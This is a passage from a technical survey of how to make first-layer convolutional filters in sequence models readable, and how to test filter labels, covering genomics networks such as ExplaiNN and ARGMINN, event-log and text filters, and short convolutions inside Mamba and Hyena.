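In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the rule network averaged 54% accuracy in its local version and 52% in its global one, against 78% for the k-mers from their own method. The global version sometimes found no rules. On one dataset, however, the local version reached 97.1% with an average of 1.6 patterns, while an ordinary convolutional network with 1,024 filters reached 97.4%. When the data follow a short rule, this kind of network can find it with almost no loss of accuracy.

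### Exponential activations for DNA

Weights of 0 and 1 suit event logs better than DNA. A DNA filter needs graded weights because a protein may bind strongly to one letter at a position, weakly to another and hardly at all to the other two. Genomics researchers have therefore focused on getting whole motifs into single filters. Large pooling blocks are one way to do this, as Koo and Eddy found, but they discard information about position.

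Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, changed only the function applied to the first-layer scores, from ReLU to the exponential. The exponential multiplies the output by about 2.7 for each extra point of score. In tests on artificial sequences, the change consistently made the first-layer motifs easier to interpret.

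Suppose a whole motif scores 6 on one filter, or 3 on each of two filters that hold half of it. With ReLU, both designs give the next layer a total of 6. With an exponential activation, the single filter gives e⁶ ≈ 403, while the two halves give about 20 each, or about 40 in total. The exponential therefore makes a filter that holds the whole motif stand out much more clearly from partial matches, which probably encourages training to put the motif in one filter.

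Exponential activations work in networks with very different pooling. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (2023) describes a shallow network that pools over blocks of 50 positions and a deeper one with two convolutional layers before its first pooling step, which uses blocks of 4. The deeper design normally spreads motifs over several filters, but with exponential activations both networks learn robust motifs in the first layer.

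However, exponential activations do not prevent mixing. They preserve the order of scores, so a filter that accepts two unrelated patterns must still accept a hybrid. They can even exaggerate the problem. In the earlier example, where AB and CD scored 3 and their hybrid AD scored 6, the hybrid's output would be 20 times theirs instead of twice theirs.

### One filter per subnetwork

Novakovsky and colleagues' network, ExplaiNN, prevents later layers from combining fragments from different filters by giving each filter its own separate unit. Each unit has one filter of width 19 with an exponential activation, followed by max pooling and two small fully connected layers that reduce the result to one number. The final layer is linear, so a unit's contribution to a prediction is its output multiplied by a weight.

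ExplaiNN recovered 19 of the 33 types of binding motif in the dataset of 50 proteins with 100 units, and 21 with 300 units. That is about as many as filter reading and TF-MoDISco each recovered from the more complex DanQ. ExplaiNN's advantage is that its structure shows directly how much each filter contributes. It also predicted binding better than three ordinary convolutional networks and nearly as well as DanQ.

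The filters still need to be sorted, and ranking units by their contribution to the predictions is more reliable than looking only at their weights. Several units learned the motif of the protein CTCF, and some of them had negative weights for predicting CTCF binding. Those units contributed almost nothing to the predictions, so their weights are not good evidence that the motif prevents binding. When Novakovsky and colleagues trained a 100-unit model for each of 163 proteins, the best motif came from one of the ten most important units for 139 of the proteins.

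They also tried fixing the filters in advance, using up to 1,492 motifs from the JASPAR database. Every filter then had a known label, but the model predicted DNA accessibility in immune cells much less well than one that learned 300 filters from scratch. Letting training adjust the filters closed most of that gap, but more than 35% of the filters changed so much that they no longer resembled their original motifs, so a label assigned in advance is reliable only if the filter stays fixed.

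ExplaiNN's main limitation comes from its final sum. Tseng and colleagues prove that ExplaiNN cannot learn a rule in which the motif pairs A+B and C+D each make a sequence positive, but A+D and C+B each make it negative. This is the hybrid problem with whole motifs in place of single events. On artificial data built around a similar rule for the two halves of the REST binding site, ExplaiNN reached 73.4% accuracy, while a network that can learn interactions reached 90.9%.

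The same problem can occur with real data. Novakovsky and colleagues compared ExplaiNN with DeepSTARR, an ordinary deep network that predicts the activity of enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase gene activity) in fruit flies. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.61 for ExplaiNN and 0.68 for DeepSTARR on one type of enhancer, and 0.71 and 0.74 on another. ExplaiNN could learn how the distance between two copies of one motif matters, because a single unit handles both copies, but it could not learn how the distance between different motifs matters. When predicting accessible DNA in 81 types of immune cell, however, its correlation was only 1–2% lower than a more complex model's.

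The method remains in use. *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (2025) uses ExplaiNN, among other tools, to find the motifs of poorly studied human proteins.

### Penalising overlap between filters

Tseng and colleagues designed ARGMINN, the network that learned the REST rule, so that motifs can be read directly from its filters while the network still learns how motifs interact. It has a single convolutional layer, followed by attention layers that learn which combinations and spacings of motifs matter. Because the attention layers could also join fragments of a motif from different filters, ARGMINN penalizes overlap between filters.

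At each position, the filter with the highest activation claims the letters in its window. Any other filter that is active in an overlapping window then incurs a penalty of

(its activation) × (size of the first filter's weights on the shared letters) × (size of its own weights on the shared letters)

where "size" means the sum of the absolute weights. Take two filters of width 4, with the second window starting two letters after the first. They share two letters, which are in slots 3 and 4 of the first filter and slots 1 and 2 of the second. If the weights there have sizes of 4 and 2 and the second filter's activation is 3, the penalty is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. It drops to zero if either filter has no weight on the shared letters, or if the second filter is inactive.

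A second penalty, on the absolute size of all the weights, encourages sparse filters. As in the event-log networks, both penalties start at zero and phase in later, here after the first 10 of 40 epochs.

For six artificial datasets, Tseng and colleagues report results on 11 planted motifs. ARGMINN found each of them exactly once and returned no irrelevant patterns. No dataset had more than three planted motifs and each network had eight filters, so some of the filters probably fell silent. These are the results for five real datasets:

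| Network | Relevant motifs missed, out of 18 | Irrelevant patterns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN | 1 | 9 | 74.8% |
| Ordinary three-layer network | 7 | 12 | 75.3% |
| ExplaiNN | 3 | 12 | 75.9% |

ARGMINN recovers the most motifs but is about half a percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the other networks gain accuracy from signals that carry little information about motifs, such as the overall share of G and C in a sequence. ARGMINN was the most accurate on all six artificial datasets, where motifs were the only useful signal.

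The comparison has two weaknesses. The list of relevant motifs includes only those that at least one method found, so a motif that every method missed doesn't count against any of them. The networks were also all small, with at most 20 first-layer filters, so the penalty compared with a large genomic model may be higher.

Tseng and colleagues also showed that unclear filters can make a network easy to fool. They trained an ordinary network to detect the SPI1 motif with 88% accuracy, then built sequences that lacked the motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the network's filters. Accuracy fell to 55%. They report that ARGMINN is not vulnerable to this attack because its filters match the real motif, but they give no accuracy figure for it.

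Tseng and colleagues also added the overlap penalty to an ordinary convolutional network, and the logos of its first-layer filters became clean and distinct. But the penalty still allows two neighbouring filters to hold the two halves of a long motif, since the halves don't overlap. It also doesn't compare the n-grams that one filter accepts, so a filter can respond to one motif in some sequences and an unrelated motif in others without being penalized for overlap. The penalty on weight size may discourage this, but only indirectly.

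### Choosing a constraint

The methods address two different problems, and few of them solve both:

| Constraint | Can one filter still mix patterns? | Can one pattern still be spread over several filters? |
|---|---|---|
| One event per slot | Only through partial matches | Yes |
| Exact matches only | No | Yes, because each variant needs its own filter |
| Logical rule | Yes, but the rule lists them | No, because the network has a single rule |
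| Exponential activation | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| One filter per subnetwork | Yes | Duplicates are common, but later layers can't join fragments |
| Overlap penalty | Yes | Only as neighbouring pieces |

Limiting each slot to one event is a sensible first choice for event logs with a small vocabulary, especially with only a few hundred sequences, where the constraint may even improve accuracy. If events can be missing or vary within a pattern, and the positive class isn't rare, a logical rule is a better fit. Exact matching is worth the extra training effort when every alarm needs a complete justification, such as when accusing someone of cheating.

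For DNA, an exponential activation is the easiest option because it requires no other changes to the network. ExplaiNN suits tasks in which motifs act mostly independently, and ARGMINN suits those in which their combinations and spacing matter. Clustering the top windows afterwards is still a useful check for mixed filters, because none of the three methods fully prevents them.

Text is the hardest case. The constraints on single weights require one-hot input, since a weight on one coordinate of an embedding affects every word at once. Allowing only one event per slot also removes a main advantage of filters, that a filter for "still working perfect" also responds to "still working great". In Dong and colleagues' tests on text, their constraint lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 95.4% on a set of questions and raised it from 97.6% to 97.9% on the Reuters data.

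An unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same split, is a useful baseline for any dataset. If the two networks are equally accurate, the readable filters are probably enough for the task. A gap like the one between ExplaiNN and DeepSTARR suggests that the constrained network can't represent something in the data, in which case its filters, however clear, leave out part of the explanation.

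## Checking that a filter means what its label says

A label such as "still works well" is a claim about which n-grams a filter accepts, and it can be wrong even if every n-gram it was based on is real. Testing it can take from a few minutes of computing to a study with volunteers. The quick tests are worth running first, because a label that fails one needs rewriting before anyone runs the slower ones.

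### Precision and recall

The cheapest test compares the label with the filter's matches on held-out data, meaning text that played no part in training the model or writing the label:

1. Write the label as a rule that a program can apply to any window.
2. Run the filter over the held-out data and record which windows reach its threshold.
3. Apply the rule to the same windows.
4. Calculate the label's precision, which is the share of windows fitting the rule that reach the threshold, and its recall, which is the share of windows reaching the threshold that fit the rule.

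Suppose the top ten n-grams for a width-3 review filter are "still works great", "still working perfectly" and eight similar phrases. The rule for "still works well" could be "still" in slot 1, a form of "work" or "run" in slot 2, and a word from a list of praise in slot 3. In the held-out reviews, 1,000 windows reach the threshold:

| Rule | Windows that fit | Of these, reach the threshold | Precision | Recall |
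|---|---|---|---|---|
| "still works well" | 400 | 380 | 95% | 38% |
| "no", then a word for a fault | 560 | 530 | 95% | 53% |
| Either rule | 960 | 910 | 95% | 91% |

The original label has excellent precision, but it misses 620 of the 1,000 matches. A random sample of those includes phrases such as "no problems with" and "no complaints about", which score slightly lower than the "still" phrases, so none made the top ten. Adding a second rule for these phrases raises recall to 91%.

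The Yelp filter with two clusters shows how this could happen in a real model. If the clusters had the same shares in new reviews, a label covering only the emphatic praise would have a recall of at most 83%, and one covering only "go wrong" would have a recall of at most 17%.

Both measures depend on the threshold. A higher one might exclude all the "no problems" phrases and give the original label nearly perfect recall, so it helps to test several. One stock phrase that occurs 300 times can also dominate the result unless distinct n-grams are also counted separately. If the label is rewritten after someone looks at the held-out matches, its next test needs new data.

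A label's precision is also different from the filter's precision in detecting the target behavior. In *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors*, the 210 distinct filters had an average precision of 0.61 on the training data, ranging from 0.30 to 1, where precision is the share of matched clips that an expert had marked as gaming. For a filter at 0.30, 70% of the matched clips were not marked as gaming, but its label can still be perfectly accurate because each filter in that network matches exactly the actions its 0s and 1s list.

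### Changing one event at a time

A label can have high precision and recall but name the wrong event. If "still" nearly always comes before "works" in the data, a filter that responds only to "works" will appear to respond to the pair. Substitution can detect this error. If the label is correct, changing an event it requires should push the window below the threshold, and changing any other event should leave it above.

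For a filter that reads the input directly, the table of slot scores already shows how each swap changes the score. The search for negative n-grams uses the same kind of swap. For example, the width-2 log filter has a threshold of 2 and the label "a failed login followed by a successful one". Replacing *fail* with *read* lowers the score from 3 to 0.5, which fits the label. But replacing *login* with *delete* gives *fail, delete*, which scores 2 and still counts as a match, so the label is too narrow.

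Substitutions can also test the whole model. *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model* presents DeepFun, a network that predicts whether a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters is accessible or carries various chemical marks and proteins. Each genetic variant is scored by the predicted probability with the alternative letter minus the probability with the usual one. Most differences are close to zero, so a variant counts as regulatory only if at least one of its predictions changes by more than 0.1. If the network relies on the motif in a filter's label, changing the motif's important letters should usually affect the predictions more than changing the letters around it.

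Max pooling can hide the effect of replacing an event. The log "fail, login, fail, login, read, delete" still has a pooled value of 3 after *read* replaces the first *fail*, because the second copy of the pattern remains. The model's output can also change because of other filters that cover the altered event. Recording both the filter's score and the model's output helps to distinguish these cases. In text, the replacement words should be common in that slot, because slot scores for rare combinations can be close to random.

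### Switching the filter off

A label can be accurate even if the model hardly uses the filter. Ablation tests how much the model uses it, but the result depends on what replaces the filter's output. For example, a filter that outputs 5 for every sequence carries no information. Replacing its output with zero would still shift every prediction, while replacing it with its average would change nothing.

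The DeepFun study measured each first-layer filter's overall influence by replacing its output at every position with its mean over the test set, then comparing the new predictions with the originals. The influence was the sum of the squared changes across all predicted features. The study repeated this procedure ten times and averaged the results.

If a network max-pools over the whole sequence, it is better to replace a filter's pooled value with its average across many logs than to replace every window's value with the mean. After ReLU, the five windows in the running log example have values of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7, but the final layer normally receives the maximum, 3. Replacing every window with the mean would therefore lower the pooled value as well as remove the information in it. DeepFun pools over only three positions, so the problem is probably smaller there.

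Ablation measures a filter's importance, but testing its label also requires comparing the effect on reviews that contain the labelled pattern with the effect on those that don't. If "still works well" is a complete description, switching off the filter should mainly change predictions for reviews that contain such phrases. Large changes in other reviews would suggest that the filter also detects a pattern the label omits. Small changes everywhere are harder to interpret, because a near-duplicate filter may still detect the same phrases. Switching off similar filters together avoids this problem.

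DeepFun also checked its labels against independent evidence. In one version of the model, 108 of the 300 first-layer filters had database matches. For each of these, the paper compared the filter's influence on different predictions with the activity of the matching protein's gene, using 138 samples from 44 tissues. This comparison makes sense because a protein cannot bind DNA in a tissue that doesn't make it.

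But the study keeps only each filter's best database match, which hides mixing here too. If a filter also detects a second, unrelated motif, the comparison would ignore it, and that motif would probably weaken the correlation for the first. Someone could then reject a label that was partly right. It would be safer to keep every match that passes the cut-off and group similar motifs together.

### Training again from new random starts

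A pattern that appears in one trained network may be an accident of its starting weights. Retraining with different starting weights shows whether the pattern returns. In genomics, researchers can look for the same database motif in each network. For text or logs, they can run both networks over the same held-out windows and check whether any filter in the new network accepts most of the old filter's matches.

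In *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 networks to predict 30 measured features of DNA in pancreatic islets, the cell clusters that include the body's insulin-producing cells. The networks had ten combinations of settings, including the number and size of their filters.

On average, only 29 of a network's 320 first-layer filters matched a known motif. A larger number, 177, counted as informative, but that only required their output to vary. At least 148 filters per network therefore varied without matching any motif in the database. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues suggest that some of these hold undiscovered motifs, but fragments and mixtures of known motifs could also fail to match.

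Across the 1,000 networks, 373 known motifs appeared in more than 50. That cut-off is lenient, because a motif with a 5% chance of a false match in each network would appear in about 50 by luck. The most frequent motifs are far above it:

| Motif | Networks with a matching filter, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| FOXA1 | 838 |
| CTCF | 833 |
| SP1 | 677 |
| RFX6 | 556 |
| HNF1A | 418 |

The recurring motifs included those of all six proteins whose binding the networks had learned to predict, and those of RFX6 and HNF1A, two other proteins that are important in the pancreas. This is good evidence that the networks found useful biology. Many of the 373 motifs are nearly the same, though, so there are fewer distinct patterns than that. For instance, filters that matched SP1 also tended to match SP2, SP3 and WT1.

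A filter's name can recur across networks and still be wrong, because every network may learn the same fragment of a motif, and that fragment may resemble the wrong protein's motif. Koo and Eddy's planted-motif experiments show how easily such fragments are misnamed.

A pattern that doesn't reappear after retraining may still correctly describe the original filter, which is the one that needs explaining. Retraining is more informative about mixing, because patterns that share a filter only by accident should often end up in different filters in the new network.

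The main drawback is that training is slow. One pass through DeepFun's training data took about eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, and training takes many passes.

### Untrained filters as a baseline

Filters with random weights can also look meaningful. Yu (2021), in *On minimizers and convolutional filters*, connected them to minimizers, which genome software uses to save memory. The software gives every k-mer a number by a fixed formula and keeps only the lowest-numbered k-mer, called the minimizer, in each stretch of DNA. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so they often share a minimizer. A random filter followed by max pooling does essentially the same thing, except that the number is the filter's score and the highest is kept instead of the lowest.

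Such a filter is more likely to select some k-mers than others. If its weights come from a normal distribution, two k-mers' scores differ only because of the slots where their letters differ, so k-mers with more differences tend to have scores further apart. A k-mer that differs from the rest of its group in more slots is therefore more likely to have an extreme score. Among AAA, AAC and TGT, for example, TGT would have the highest score in 41% of random filters, and AAA and AAC in about 30% each.

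Yu also proved that, on average, a random filter gives higher scores to k-mers that are similar to its highest-scoring k-mer than to less similar ones. The filter's top-ranked k-mers will therefore include many near copies of one k-mer, and their logo can look like a motif. In simulations with repetitive DNA, random filters of width 8 selected k-mers that were more alike than those selected by ordinary random minimizers.

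The proofs apply only before training, but they still matter for trained networks because a filter that training barely changed could keep a neat pattern from its random initialization.

Precision and recall can't identify a random filter, because its label may be accurate if the filter really does prefer those k-mers. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy, labelled by the same procedure, is more useful. If a third of the untrained filters match a database motif, a match rate of 36% after training is little evidence that training taught the filters motifs. The same comparison works for the number of clusters in a filter and for the link between its matches and a class.

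### The polysemanticity index

A baseline is especially important for claims about mixing, since a clustering algorithm may divide even random points into groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built chance levels into a score for image networks. They took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each channel, used CLIP to turn the patches into vectors, and divided them into two to five clusters. The index combines three measurements:

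- **Separation:** how much closer each patch is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.
- **Class alignment:** how well the clusters correspond to the labelled classes of the images.
- **Distinctness:** how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second-best, out of 1,602 descriptions.

Each measurement is then compared with 20 randomised versions and converted to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the chance level. The index is the product of the three values, so a channel at chance on all of them scores 0.5³ = 0.125. A channel two standard deviations above chance on all three scores 0.88³ = 0.68. If one of its values drops to chance, the score falls to 0.39.

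The index separated channels in the last block of ResNet-50 from randomised data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, and scored them higher than channels in the previous block. However, the baseline for separation is flawed. Gupta and Kumar describe making it by rotating all the vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the separation score should change only through random variation in the clustering. Drawing patches at random from other channels would give a more meaningful baseline.

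The distinctness measure can also give a high score when two clusters have the same meaning. For example, both clusters could fit the description "dog" much better than any other description.

The rankings were also unstable. With 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.42. For distinctness alone, switching to a different text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21. A high score is a reason to inspect a channel, but small score differences between channels are unreliable.

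Gupta and Kumar then ran a substitution test on ten high-scoring channels. When they replaced the patch that most activated a channel with another patch from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 on their scale. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real, but a mixed channel should respond strongly to both of its patterns. The drop may mean that the second kind of patch activates the channel less strongly in the first kind of image, or that some channels are less mixed than their scores suggest.

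Nobody appears to have applied the index to sequence filters, and it would need changes. Class alignment would penalise the Yelp filter, because both its patterns indicate a positive review. A text model could replace CLIP for reviews, while DNA would need something like a motif database. For the baseline, one could draw the event in each slot at random, in proportion to its frequency there, then cluster the random n-grams that pass the threshold.

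### A count of mixed features that its authors withdrew

A study of financial data by Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, shows what can happen without such controls. They examined a six-layer Mamba network, a type of sequence model that carries a running summary of earlier inputs. The network predicted share returns from about 21 years of daily market data. They studied sparse autoencoder features rather than filters, but the problems they found could also affect filters.

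Roy and colleagues have withdrawn two findings from an earlier version of the study. One was that the features identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly. The other was that single-meaning features replaced mixed ones in later layers, from 251 mixed features in layer 1 to 66 single-meaning features in layer 5.

The first problem was leakage, where information about the correct answer reaches the model by a route that makes the test meaningless. A separate statistical model had assigned the market labels using some of the same quantities that the network received as inputs. The network had also learned to predict those labels as a side task. Roy and colleagues removed the three overlapping inputs and the side task, corrected the list of companies, and added market labels based on other data. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of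 1:

| Method of identifying the original market labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Features, with leakage | 1.00 |
| Features, with controls | 0.398 |
| Features from an untrained Mamba, with controls | 0.364 |
| Simple classifier on the raw inputs, with controls | 0.435 |

Most of what remained after the controls was therefore available without training. Each source of leakage alone gave an F1 of about 0.37 to 0.40, and only the two together produced the perfect score. Held-out data does not protect against this kind of error. The original study's tests on separate time periods, including two financial crises, did not reveal the leakage because it was present in all of them.

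The second problem was the way the study counted mixed features. It measured how often each feature was active in each of the three market states, scaled the rates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy, which is highest when the rates are equal. Features above 0.7 counted as mixed and those below 0.3 as single-meaning:

| Scaled activity in the three states | Entropy | Category |
|---|---|---|
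| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | mixed |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.86 | mixed |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.58 | neither |
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.21 | single-meaning |

Whether a feature counts as mixed depends on how concentrated its activity is in one market state, not on whether it responds to unrelated patterns. A feature three times as active in one state as in either of the others still counts as mixed. So would a feature that tracked only trading volume, if volume were similar in all three states.

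With the controls in place, the trend across layers disappeared. In every layer, 64 to 68 of the 67 to 69 active features counted as mixed, and at most one had a single meaning. Roy and colleagues now rely on continuous measures, which also show almost no change between layers.

In their ablation test, switching off the active features in the last layer raised the model's squared error by 0.122, compared with 0.00002 for the same number of random features. But the model predicted returns slightly worse than a constant guess, so the test shows that the features affect the output, not that they help the model predict anything.

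People can make the same mistake with event logs. If a script labels a session as an attack whenever it contains three failed logins, a filter that tracks the label perfectly may have learned only the script's rule.

### Asking people to use the label

The most expensive tests check whether a label helps someone who relies on it. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, ran a simple version with text classifiers that had 30 filters each. They showed crowd workers a cloud of the n-grams each filter had selected, with larger type for higher scores, and asked which class the cloud suggested. Ten workers judged each filter, and it received a high rating if their answers agreed with how the final layer used it.

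The researchers then ranked the filters by rating and switched off ten at a time. On Yelp reviews, removing the top ten hurt performance most, and removing the bottom ten slightly improved it. On Amazon reviews, removing the bottom ten slightly hurt performance. The ratings were therefore a useful guide to which filters mattered. But a filter could get a low rating either because its n-grams were unclear or because the model used a clear pattern for an unexpected class.

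A second experiment showed the limits of these judgements. The classifiers decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and they tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Some filters responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which contain both an occupation and a gender. Most workers judged those filters relevant to the occupation, so they were kept. Removing the filters that workers rejected, about 11 of the 30, still reduced the gender bias. When one annotator instead removed every filter with prominent gendered phrases, bias fell further, and the F1 score dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

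With abusive messages, following the workers' judgements increased the bias. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers again left these on. "Abusive language" was a reasonable label for such a filter, but it omitted the filter's response to mentions of women, which caused the harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point out that a filter with one useful pattern and one harmful pattern is hard to fix by switching it off.

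In two stricter tests, people predict the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant finds a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a participant given the log *read, fail, login, read, delete, login* and the filter's label might predict "alert" in the first test and suggest replacing *fail* with *read* in the second.

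Participants can often guess the output without any explanation, especially for reviews, where reading the text is usually enough. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, therefore measures predictions before and after showing the explanation, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. Both times, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design with both human participants and language models as judges.

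If participants are right 80% of the time without a filter's label and 82% with it, the label adds only two percentage points. Unusual inputs make the test more sensitive. For example, most people would call "things go wrong when they get busy" a complaint, so only someone with an accurate label for the Yelp filter would expect the phrase to push the model's prediction towards praise.

An explanation can make predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two language models to explain their behaviour, then testing whether five other models could use the explanations to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the confident, specific claims in the explanations were often wrong. A precise label with low recall could similarly mislead an expert who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

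Researchers have run both kinds of simulation on at least one network with sequence filters. Pinto (2025), in *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, continued the work on students who game their learning software. Education researchers, with or without much knowledge of machine learning, used the network's explanations to predict its outputs accurately and to find changes that would alter those outputs. In a separate interview, an expert judged most of the learned patterns to be valid signs of gaming, even though they were missing from an earlier set of patterns written by experts.

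This answers part of the earlier concern that filters with about 12 features each would be too complicated to use. But the participants worked with an unusually easy kind of filter, which either matches exactly or has no effect, so its explanation is the complete rule. An ordinary filter gives partial matches some score, can accept hybrids of two patterns, and influences the output alongside many other filters. For ordinary text filters, the crowd workers' guesses about classes seem to be the closest anyone has come to a simulation test, and there appears to be no equivalent for DNA.

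## Convolutions inside current sequence models

In a one-layer text classifier, the convolution does almost all the computation before the final layer, but in many current models it is a small step inside a much larger block. Mamba applies a convolution of width 4 just before it updates its state, the running summary of earlier events. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) proposed Hyena as a replacement for attention. Hyena makes several projected copies of its input and applies a short convolution to each (of width 3, according to *How do Hyenas deal with Human Speech?*, 2024). It then combines the results by multiplying them and applying filters as long as the sequence.

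Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, uses a successor to Hyena. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its three kinds of block. The main filters cover 7 letters in the first kind, 128 letters in the second and the whole sequence in the third. A few attention layers sit between these blocks.

Most of these convolutions are depthwise. The model represents each event as a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, called channels, and a depthwise convolution processes each channel separately. A width-4 text filter over embeddings of 300 numbers has 1,200 weights, while a depthwise filter of the same width has four weights per channel.

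### One number per event

Write xₜ for a channel's value at position t and w_k for its weight at lag k, meaning k events back. The channel's output is

yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + … + wₙ₋₁xₜ₋ₙ₊₁

In the first layer, xₜ depends only on the event at position t. The model may rescale and project the event's embedding first, but each event v still has a single value, a(v), in that channel. The slot score of event v at lag k is therefore w_k × a(v).

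If w_k is positive, the slot ranks events in the order of a(v). If w_k is negative, it ranks them in reverse, and if w_k is zero, it scores them all equally. An ordinary filter can rank events differently in every slot. For example, the log filter with width 2 ranks *fail* above *login* above the rest in slot 1, but ranks them *login, delete, fail, read* in slot 2. These orders neither match nor reverse each other, so no depthwise channel can reproduce the filter's table. Adding a constant to a slot wouldn't help, because it leaves the order unchanged.

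A depthwise channel can still pick out *fail, login*. Give *fail* the number 1, *login* −1 and the other two events 0, then use a weight of 1 for the previous event and −1 for the current one:

| Previous event | then *fail* | then *login* | then *read* | then *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| login | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| read | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| delete | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

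The right pair scores highest, but making *fail* the best event in slot 1 also made it the worst in slot 2. The channel could not be adjusted to favour *fail, fail* as well, though an ordinary filter easily could.

Wider windows have the same limitation. The best event for any slot has either the highest or the lowest a(v), so a channel's highest-scoring possible n-gram contains at most two different events, leaving aside ties and zero weights. In a DNA model, a first-layer channel could have GTG as its clear best match, but not CACGTG, which needs all four letters.

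### Building an n-gram from several channels

Two channels can rebuild the log filter. One has a weight of zero for the current event and carries the slot 1 scores, and the other has a weight of zero for the previous event and carries the slot 2 scores. Their sum is the original score without its bias. Similarly, n channels can rebuild any filter of width n. But Mamba applies a nonlinear function to each channel before later steps combine them, so the sum is no longer exact.

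Channels can also combine by multiplication. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with sequences in which the probabilities for the next event depend on the last k events. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the model had to estimate them by counting which events had followed each run of k events so far.

For k = 1, they proved that a simplified one-layer Mamba with a width-2 convolution can make the best possible prediction. In their construction, one set of channels copies the current event and another copies the previous event. The state update multiplies each channel in the first set by each in the second, which gives 1 for the pair that has just occurred and 0 for every other pair. The state sums these products over the sequence. After *read, fail, login, read, delete, login*, the state holds a count of 1 for each of the five pairs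 that occurred. The last event, *login*, then selects the counts for pairs that begin with *login*, which are 1 for *login, read* and 0 for the other three. Adding 1 to each count, to allow for pairs not yet seen, gives *read* a probability of 2/5 and the other three events 1/5 each.

Each channel in this construction detects a single event rather than a pair, so a list of its top n-grams would show that event in one slot and anything in the other. The multiplication also rules out hybrids, since *fail, delete* adds only to its own count.

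In experiments, one-layer Mamba models closely matched the best prediction. They failed without the convolution, but a version that kept it and dropped the other nonlinear steps did as well as the full model. The convolution's window had to cover at least k + 1 events. With a width of 1, the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 leave the simplified model in the same state, although the best estimate that 1 comes next is 1/4 for the first and 3/4 for the second. The trained models shared some properties with the construction, such as keeping nearly all past counts, but their channels may not have been equally clean copies.

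### Weights that depend on the current event

In a newer variant, the filter weights depend on the current token. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) motivates this with "the old can opener" and "the old can swim", where the last word determines how the earlier ones fit together.

This removes the restriction that makes ordinary filters accept hybrids. Suppose a channel gives "very" the number 1 and "not" −1. Suppose also that the weight on the previous word is 1 when the current word is "good" and −1 when it is "bad", and that the current word adds nothing itself:

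| Phrase | Weight on previous word | Previous word's number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| very bad | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| not good | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The channel accepts both praise phrases and rejects both complaints. But "very" no longer has its own slot score, so reading the channel requires a separate table for each current word.

Sieberling and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

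| Model | No short convolution | Fixed weights | Weights set by the current event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 18.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 17.95 |
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 |

The extra parameters don't explain the last column, since enlarging the fixed-weight Mamba-2 to the same size only brought it to 19.26. Fixed weights help less consistently than the table suggests. On another text collection, they raised Mamba-2's perplexity from 80.8 to 83.5.

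### Why later filters have no list of n-grams

As in any deeper network, later layers have no single a(v) for each event, because the value depends on context. The value for *login* might be 2 after three failed attempts and 0 at the start of an ordinary session, so two windows with the same four events can have the highest and lowest scores in the data.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) gives the combined reach of the convolutions in a 48-layer model as 4 × 48 = 192 events. Successive windows overlap, so each layer adds only three events to the current one, for a total of 145. There are still far too many possible n-grams of that length to list, and the state also carries information from further back.

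Even in the first layer of Hyena and Evo 2, the derivation covers only the short filters applied directly to the projected input. It doesn't cover the main filters, including those of length 7, because their inputs are products of the short filters' outputs, which already depend on several letters.

A channel's weights are still informative, and they can be compared directly, unlike slot scores in an ordinary filter, because all the slots in a channel multiply the same kind of number. If only w₁ is far from zero, the channel passes forward the previous position's value. To understand such a channel, we need to know what information it moves, which a list of top windows may not show.

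### Moving information to the next position

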